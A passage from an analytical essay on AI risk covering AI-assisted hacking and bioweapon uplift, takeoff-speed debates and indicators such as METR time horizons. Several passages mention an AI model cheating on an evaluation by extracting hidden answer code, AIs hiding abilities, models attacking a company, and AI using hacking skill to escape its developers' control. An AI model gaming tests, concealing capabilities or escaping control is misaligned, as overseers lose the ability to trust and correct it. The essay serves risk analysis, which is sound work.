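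Other obstacles will probably last longer. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does. A real attacker would also have to set up a laboratory and obtain supplies, which the trial's participants did not. In 2025, models already beat experts on biology tests without helping novices much in the laboratory, so higher scores since then don't prove that this has changed. Repeating the trial with current models would provide much better evidence than the old result or the new scores. It should include people with some laboratory training, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers, and are likely to become dangerous with AI's help before complete beginners do.

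### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

Hacking skill has advanced faster. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's thresholds, grades dangerous abilities as "High" or, more seriously, "Critical". Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that in December OpenAI was preparing for its next models to reach High. Its models' scores on an exercise in breaking into a prepared system had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.

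Eight months later OpenAI was worrying about the level above. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in development. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, without human help.
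- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, when given only a broad goal.

Both conditions describe a hacker who needs no supervision, and few human professionals would meet either. OpenAI had not established that Astra met either one, but it paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules because it had preliminary results and expert opinions that it couldn't dismiss. Astra was also far from superhuman in general, as its September score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games showed.

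### From an assisted break-in to a broken cipher

Real attackers had started to hand over their work to AI well before this. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to run an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic's account of the case, estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in for a few important decisions. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, but the attackers still got into a small number of targets.

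Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 this way of working had spread to every kind of attacker the company investigated, from state spies to extortion gangs and a lone activist using stolen access to the model. Anthropic found no hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so attackers had done all this with weaker ones. Anthropic selected the most notable cases it detected on its own service, so they show what attackers can do with AI but not how often they do it.

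Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and one researcher found an attack in July 2026 that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK. HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or published a piece of software. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

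Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Reducing a scheme from 128 bits to 64 makes it 2⁶⁴ times easier to break, or about 18 billion billion times. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack did no harm. But many criminal groups could afford $100,000, and a similar discovery about a system already in use could be very damaging if someone malicious made it first.

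### Do defenders gain as much?

HAWK is also an example of AI helping defenders. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports that the designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack, before anyone relied on it. Defenders have other advantages. They can search their own source code for flaws before releasing it, a single repair can protect every user, and AI companies can give them the best models first. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument from earlier bug-finding programs also suggests that AI can help defenders.

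That argument is strongest for organisations that repair their software quickly. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the owner installs the repair, and attackers can study a published repair to learn where the flaw was. If attackers need 30 days to build a working attack from it, and a hospital takes 40 days to install the repair, the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 39 days unless the hospital also speeds up. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan lists insecure software designs and flaws in widely shared open-source code among the reasons that systems stay vulnerable. OpenAI wants many defenders to have access to strong models, not just a few selected organisations.

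Anthropic's cases suggest that attackers are already moving faster. In the past, when security companies learned to recognise a group's malicious software, the group had to spend time and money building new tools. A group linked to Russian intelligence now has AI agents that detect when a security product has flagged its software and rewrite the software until it evades detection. In another case, attackers went from one stolen credential to complete control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, too fast for a security team that reviews its alerts each morning.

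In the long run, defenders may well gain the advantage in software, because they can find and remove flaws that attackers would otherwise use. The transition is the dangerous period, and its length depends less on AI than on how quickly hospitals, water companies and small firms can repair or replace old systems.

The argument is much weaker for biology because nobody can send a repair to eight billion human bodies. AI may help scientists design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to the population while the disease spreads. Scientists may also have no existing treatment to start from if the weapon is novel. Defence therefore relies more on keeping dangerous help away from attackers, so failures in the filters matter a great deal.

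### Is this the same danger as loss of control?

Anthropic's risk reports distinguish misuse from loss of control, with separate analyses for weapons and for AI that acts harmfully on its own. The two risks also need different remedies. Filters and identity checks do nothing about a model with dangerous aims of its own, and faithful obedience makes a model more dangerous when its user is a terrorist.

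Misuse may also arrive before sabotage by the AI itself. In its February report, Anthropic considers serious sabotage by an AI inside a company at least plausible once models are roughly as capable as its own research scientists, because people would then let them do important technical work with little supervision. Help with known weapons requires less capability, and Anthropic was already treating its models as able to give it.

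That seems mostly right for biology. A misaligned AI could in principle use a pathogen to threaten or kill people, but it would need a laboratory and someone to work in it. Better knowledge of virology does little to help it escape its developers.

Hacking skill is different, because a misaligned AI could use it to escape its developers' control. The barriers that contain an AI are mostly software, and an AI that can break into well-defended systems without help may be able to break through those too. OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't mention a malicious user. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the Astra announcement, treats the dangers of hacking skill and misalignment together. After the Astra finding and a separate incident in which its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI began to require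 stronger evidence throughout training that its models were aligned, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. Anthropic made a similar connection when it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in tests of hacking ability.

AI systems seem to be gaining the hacking skill needed to break out well before they reach general human-level ability. For a lasting escape, an AI would also need a reason to leave, computers to run on and a way to stay hidden, and it could take much longer for all of those to be in place.

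The two dangers can also combine. If a hostile government stole the weights of a model like Astra, it could remove the safeguards and run copies where the developer's staff couldn't watch them. Even if the government wanted only a better weapon, it would also be responsible for controlling the model, probably with less skill and caution than the company that trained it.

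## How long might AI stay near human level?

People can respond to an AI that breaks into hospitals or helps with a known weapon if far stronger systems don't follow within weeks. How much time they have depends on the speed of takeoff. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days.

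The moderate takeoff category is very wide. A legislature could respond to a takeoff that lasted five years, but probably not to one that lasted two months. AI's uneven ability also makes it unclear when a takeoff begins.

### Christiano's economic test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic definition instead. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he calls takeoff slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than current growth.

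Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still be very valuable. If investors will pay for an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth paying half as much for one that could only transform it. Christiano therefore expects weaker systems to disrupt industries and armies, probably years before any AI can overpower everyone.

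History gives some support to Christiano's gradual pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found cases only before 3000 BC, when the figures are very rough. Even the Industrial Revolution fits the gradual pattern.

But a takeoff that passes this test could still surprise people. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and AI produces just over 1. Total output in successive years is then about 101, 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. Output almost doubles in the four years up to 200, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference, so the takeoff counts as slow. Output grows by about 2% in the first of those years, which nobody would find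 strange, but it grows by 50% three years later and doubles the year after that.

### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks the economy may grow much as usual until an AI kills everyone. He and Christiano argued about this online in September 2021, and Yudkowsky's main example was human evolution. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, without much effect on the world. It roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans, which led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky concludes that a modest change in a mind's design can sometimes enormously change what it can do, and that AI developers might stumble on such a change.

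Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or invent technology, so it could leave easy improvements unused for millions of years. AI companies are looking for those improvements because customers will pay for them. Yudkowsky partly accepted this but answered that the human case still shows such jumps are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for.

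They also disagreed about which inventions AI resembles. Yudkowsky compared it to the atomic bomb, the first aeroplane and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that suddenly overtook the best human Go players. Christiano compared it to ships, computers and chess programs, which improved steadily. He thought AlphaGo leapt ahead because a large company had taken on a problem that individual programmers used to work on, and he expected fewer leaps in a field that had already received huge investment. That explanation seems right to me for many past jumps, and it makes a sudden leap by an obscure AI project less likely. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts likewise finds no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely with AGI than with other technologies, where such jumps are very rare, but it treats the question as open.

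Yudkowsky's point about the economy is stronger. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thinks AI could end the world while most people still can't buy a self-driving car, because the need for government approval can delay the cars without delaying the catastrophe. Christiano answered that some countries would let companies build factories, robots and solar panels, so growth would still show up somewhere. Perhaps it would, but an AI could gain control of computers and weapons before it had built any factories. Normal economic growth is therefore poor evidence that AI is still safe.

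The hardest disagreement was about AI that improves AI. Christiano said that before any AI is great at this, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. AI might make the whole field twice as productive, then double its productivity again six months later, and again three months after that. Yudkowsky compared AI improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a small, smooth change in the cause makes a huge difference to the outcome. If each fission causes 0.999 further fissions on average, the reaction dies out, and if each causes 1.001, it keeps growing.

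Events since 2021 have mostly matched Christiano's predictions. He expected coding assistants to improve step by step and greatly speed up programming before AI became capable of ending the world, and by 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the companies that build it. Yudkowsky had said that, on his view, trillions of dollars of investment and revenue before the end of the world sounded close to impossible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reports that AI companies are now investing a larger share of US output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. But Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, and nobody has yet seen what happens when AI does all the research.

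Even if AI reaches human level gradually, that doesn't settle how long it will stay near that level. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates the claim that human-level AI will emerge suddenly from the claim that explosive progress will follow it. Christiano could therefore be right that AI will approach human level gradually, and Yudkowsky could still be right that progress will be explosive afterward.

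### When AI does the research

Eth and Davidson (2025) quantify the chain reaction in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They consider a case where AI can do all the work of an AI company's researchers and the company gets no more chips, so progress must come from software, such as better algorithms, training methods and data. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which improve the software further. But the researchers also use up the easy ideas, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

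A single number, r, shows which effect wins. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort, counted from the beginning of the field, doubles. One more doubling of efficiency therefore requires researchers to multiply that total by 2^(1/r). Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. So

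time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2.

If r is exactly 1, the extra work and the extra workers cancel out and every doubling takes equally long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last and progress fades. If r is 1.3, each takes about 0.85 times as long and progress speeds up. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month:

| Doubling of software efficiency | Days if r = 0.7 | Days if r = 1.3 |
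|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 26 |
| Third | 55 | 22 |
| Fourth | 74 | 19 |
| Fifth | 100 | 16 |
| First five together | 300 | 113 |
| First ten together | about 1,630 | about 164 |

Ten doublings of software efficiency, roughly a thousandfold increase, take almost four and a half years if r is 0.7 and less than five and a half months if r is 1.3. If r stayed at 1.3, progress would become infinite within seven months. In practice, r must fall as software nears its physical limits, but a great deal of progress could happen first.

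Even in the fading case, software becomes 32 times as efficient in the first 300 days, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly comparable to a year of recent AI progress from software and hardware together. AI could already replace its own developers during this period, so the later slowdown shouldn't reassure anyone much about the first year.

Nobody knows r for the leading companies. Eth and Davidson estimated it by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. For image recognition, their central estimate was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Their best guess for AI generally was 1 to 4, which they lowered to about 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips. Under their assumptions, they gave an explosion a 30–60% chance.

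Chan and colleagues cite later central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Eth and Davidson are among the review's many eminent authors, so it isn't independent confirmation of the model. Chan and colleagues say automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion, although they think newer systems are probably getting close.

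In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate how long takeoff would last. They ran a similar model many times with different assumptions, letting r fall as software approached its limits. Their median starting value for r was 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. Three years of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-2, which mostly produced incoherent text, and the first ChatGPT.

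Davidson and Houlden compared their results with *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI goes from superhuman programmer to superintelligent researcher in about eight months. By a rough calculation, their model gives a 20% chance of faster progress than that. Its most likely outcomes would last months or a few years, which counts as moderate in Bostrom's terms. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its estimates of the limits of software are mostly guesswork.

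### What could slow the loop

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a company with ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips for experiments may have little useful work for many of them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that extra research labour can make up for scarce computing power in its baseline model, but not in a second model where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. In the second model, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone stalls.

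Eth and Davidson hope that small experiments will be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But small experiments may not show which ideas work at the largest scale. Chan and colleagues say that existing data can't resolve this question. They also expect a shortage of new text from the internet after 2028. This shortage is easier to overcome in programming and mathematics, where computers can check an AI's attempts, than in biology.

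Tasks that resist automation are another obstacle. Eth and Davidson point out that if AI does 95% of the work, the human staff can concentrate on the last 5% and give it 20 times as much effort. But if every part of the work is essential, research can't go more than about 20 times faster until AI learns to do the remaining tasks, no matter how fast it does the rest.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. The usual model treats the two as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. In the newer model, gains in efficiency alone eventually stall on the tasks AI still can't do. Whether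 takeoff continues then depends on how fast capability grows, which the numerical example above doesn't show.

Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some leading models. If the first training run after full automation took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 75% as long, they would fit into 8 months. Eth and Davidson conclude that training would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. However, companies would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, which would leave less for improving the models.

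*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that if each cycle of AI improvement must take at least some minimum time, progress can't become infinite by any date, however much each generation improves on the last. The length of the cycles also weakens Yudkowsky's nuclear comparison. A generation of fissions lasts a tiny fraction of a second, so a reaction slightly above the threshold can grow enormously before anyone reacts. But a generation of AI lasts weeks or months, and a process only slightly above the threshold would need many generations to get out of control.

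Ord's result still allows progress to accelerate very sharply, because each generation can improve more than the last. Ord warns that bigger jumps between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by AIs of intermediate power. A company that needed three months to train each model might produce only four generations in a year, with no intermediate models to study. Slow training could therefore lengthen takeoff and still leave people with fewer warning signs.

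Inventing things in the physical world should take longer. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* describes a simulation in which superior intelligence made progress only 1.8 times as fast when the remaining problems were easy, because even random guessing soon solved them. Intelligence helped far more when there were many possibilities and the evidence was noisy, but solving those problems also required running tests. This is a good reason to doubt that a new superintelligence could invent and build unfamiliar weapons in a weekend, but a much weaker reason to expect slow progress in hacking or AI research, where computers can do most of the testing.

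### More signs, or more time to ignore them

Suppose, for illustration, that people lose the ability to stop AI after ten doublings of software efficiency. If governments need 14 months to notice, agree and act, they have plenty of time when r is 0.7, but when r is 1.3 they must start more than eight months before AI can do all the research. In that case, nearly all the useful warning has to come before takeoff, from systems that still need human help.

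That earlier period could be calm. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year but which people can measure only vaguely. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper about a benchmark, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The growth rate is the same throughout, but for years nothing happens that most people would care about. The calm could last longer if regulation kept useful AI out of the economy or if an AI hid its abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise notes that capabilities could improve faster than governments can track while the wider economy adopts AI slowly.

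A slow takeoff gives people more evidence about the danger, because they can test AIs slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, see how these misbehave and try out safeguards. But it also gives people time to get used to what they see. They tend to compare a new model with the previous one, not with what existed five years earlier, so a series of small improvements may never produce a moment that seems to call for a halt. A slow takeoff also leaves more companies and governments with powerful AI. More of them would have to agree before a halt could work, and reaching that agreement would take up some of the extra time.

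The most dangerous sequence may be a slow approach followed by a fast takeoff. For years, each new model would be manageable, and people would reasonably grow more confident that the next one would be too. Then AI would take over the last research tasks that had needed people, and progress would speed up when that confidence was highest.

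## Which measurements would show that AI is nearing the dangerous range?

If progress may speed up just when people have come to trust AI, they need a warning before something goes wrong. A good indicator changes early enough for people to respond. It is also hard to game, so a company can't change the reading without changing the thing it measures. People must also agree beforehand on what a given reading would mean, because many of them will have reasons to explain it away once they see it.

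### Milestones that lost their force

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching about 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing else. Many people then said Go was different, because it has too many positions to search and seemed to need intuition. After AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, people stopped treating Go as different from other board games.

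In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that after five-minute conversations, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. By then hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, and few of them thought the result important.

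Christiano and Yudkowsky chose a milestone together: an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, by the end of 2025. In 2022, Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores in July 2025, but no government treated that as a reason to act.

A person who plays brilliant chess or wins olympiad medals is usually clever in other ways too, but an AI can acquire the same skill differently, without those other abilities. So it was reasonable to discount each milestone after seeing how a machine had reached it. But a long run of failed predictions about what AI can't do is also evidence, which made it less reasonable to discount every milestone. Nobody, however, had said in advance what should follow from reaching any of these milestones.

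### Canaries

In *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization* (2020), Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, suggested several warning signs that human-level AI is approaching. They were AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, and AI doctors that can not just read scans but also interview patients and weigh complications. Etzioni expected that people would still have ample time to design off-switches after one of these signs appeared and before human-level AI arrived.

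Six years later, AI seems close to all three of Etzioni's canaries but hasn't clearly reached any of them. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, though no car can yet drive everywhere a person can. AI models diagnose written cases well, but they don't do a doctor's whole job. They design and run experiments but are weaker at choosing which problems to study. Etzioni chose his canaries to warn of human-level AI, and some dangers arrive earlier. OpenAI already couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. The canaries may also give their warning late, because regulators can hold back a technology that is ready, as Yudkowsky pointed out about self-driving cars.

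Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a more systematic method in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). Researchers name an event they want warning of, such as the arrival of human-level AI, and ask experts which advances it would require. The experts then map these advances, drawing an arrow from one to another wherever the first would help bring about the second. The advances with the most outgoing arrows are the canaries, or warning signs, because progress on them would help bring about many others. One example was flexible memory, the ability to store information in a reusable form and update it as new knowledge comes in.

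It is hard to say whether AI has made the advance in memory on the experts' map. Agents now keep notes and condense their own history, which is how OpenAI tripled its ARC-AGI-3 score, but a model's weights usually stay fixed after training. The experts may have been right that memory matters but wrong about its form. Unlike a list of impressive feats, a map of this kind at least gives reasons for watching a particular advance. To give warning, it would also need a test for each advance, and experts would have to redraw it whenever developers found a way around a step.

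### METR's time horizon

The most widely watched indicator measures AI against the length of human tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long each task takes. If several people succeed, METR uses the geometric mean of their times, so successful attempts of one, two and four hours count as two hours. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time people needed. One way to write such a curve is

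chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a human expert needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the *time horizon*. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which the agent usually finishes much faster. The agent's chance of success varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. METR also compares the agent with a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, who needs longer than someone who knows the code.

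Time horizons have grown very quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude Opus 3's horizon at about four minutes in March 2024. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, roughly 600 times as long. He puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, a little shorter than the 131 days that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated in January for the period since 2023.

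### Running out of tasks

METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent fails half the time, so it needs tasks that the agent fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, and the best models could solve nearly all the tasks even in the expanded set. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* counts 19 software tasks in the expanded set that were thought to take more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes. With so few failures, METR could only place the model's horizon between 5.3 and 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with that set.

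Longer tasks are expensive to make. If an expert costs $100 an hour, three attempts at a 200-hour task cost $60,000, and some attempts will fail. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended METR's measurements in November. Some of the new tasks should take people far longer, but their lengths are partly estimates, and the researchers warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

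The horizon is also easier to game when there are few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models of its time, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon noticeably. Most of the 14 were hacking contests or machine-learning exercises, which companies already train their models to do. A model can also cheat. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

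The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

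That error matters less than it seems to, because of the speed of the trend. The time until a model reaches some longer horizon is

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon).

At the current pace, the best model's horizon would grow from a working week of 40 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours in 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months. If the estimate of the present horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the date shifts by only about four months. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous at a one-year horizon and that governments need 14 months to respond. They would have to start about six months from now, when the best model's horizon would be only about 135 hours, less than a month's work. A government that waited for a half-year horizon would start about ten months too late.

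The measure's main weakness as an alarm is that no one has shown any particular horizon to be dangerous. Its tasks are self-contained, with answers a computer can check. Stealing money or deceiving an overseer is messier, and an agent might do either well or badly at any horizon.

### Paid work

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, covers messier work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers did for pay, including games, product designs, architectural drawings and animations. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the freelancer's.

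The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. Opus 5.5 was only seven weeks older than Fable 5.2, so an inspector who tested models twice a year could easily have missed the whole jump.

Astra's results show how much the kind of work matters. With a 40-hour horizon and b set to 1 in the formula above, it should succeed at about 78% of tasks that take a person 11.5 hours, but it did acceptable work on only 21% of the projects. In these projects, clients' wishes are vague, files come in many formats, and a design can meet every written requirement and still look bad. METR likewise found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

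The index is therefore a better guide than the time horizon to when AI could replace large numbers of workers, and so to dangers that depend on numbers and economic influence. But it is a poor guide to earlier dangers. When Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that Claude had done most of the work in a spying campaign, the best agent was still failing at more than 97% of freelance projects, so anyone relying on the index would have seen little to worry about.

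### How much AI research does AI do?

Many writers would watch the automation of AI research first, because it could shorten the time available to respond to every other warning sign. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of research that AI performs, along with figures on oversight and computing power. The company's first estimate was that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

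IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic concluded that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). AI counts as leading the work at AL4, where it does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude had not reached AL5 anywhere, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

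A Claude model graded Claude's contribution, using records that probably leave out much of what researchers think and say. The rise since February is more informative than the level, because a consistent bias would affect both the February figure and the later one. But neither the rise nor the level measures how fast research is going. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did everything else at their old pace, research would go only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, as Anthropic's grades suggest, the speed-up could be much larger.

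METR tried to measure the speed of AI progress directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave investigators access to internal data and staff. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. An important part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's unreleased models. Public models alone would suggest a smaller change, so an indicator built only on public releases can lag behind progress inside the companies.

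Ajeya Cotra, whose biological-anchors report supplied Karnofsky's figures and who now works at METR, thinks that such a doubling implies a far larger boost to each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that AI improves through both better software and more computing power. For overall progress to double because of software alone, software must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

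speed of software progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power stays the same, tripling the speed of research takes nine times as much labour. So the doubling needs the equivalent of roughly four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold boost, but this probably shouldn't count for much as confirmation. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found the company's staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because people answer such questions so inaccurately. The overall estimate of about a twofold boost is better supported, but outsiders can't check it properly either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers.

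Experiments could replace some of this guesswork. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered only one task, and it compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how fast people would have worked without either. Repeating it with each new model would still give a much more trustworthy trend than asking researchers how productive they feel.

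Faster research doesn't by itself show that a runaway takeoff will follow. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's finding as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. He thinks the finding rules out the most extreme claims about shortages of computing power, since Anthropic has already doubled its speed without running into one, but a shortage could still slow progress later.

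### TasteVal

If AI writes the code, good judgement about which experiments to run becomes more valuable. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this judgement, which researchers call taste, on eight new problems in AI research. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results but writes no code. The same second AI carries out the experiments in every trial, so a model can't score well just by being a better programmer.

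Each attempt gets at most 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt. If the expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2. For a company short of chips, doubling the multiplier would be like doubling the chips it can use for experiments, so this measure is directly relevant to the dispute over whether computing power will slow takeoff.

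The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

The same trials show much slower progress when measured by the quality of the final result, regardless of how quickly the model reached it. That quality has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The speed at which models find good solutions is improving much faster than the quality of their best ones. If research is limited mainly by a lack of chips, the faster trend is the one to worry about, but if it is limited mainly by a lack of new ideas, the slower trend may be the better guide.

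Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' solutions for new ideas. They found combinations and modifications of published methods, but no invented components. This offers limited reassurance, because the human experts didn't invent anything either, and a 40-hour problem with a clear score may not require invention. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, but with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

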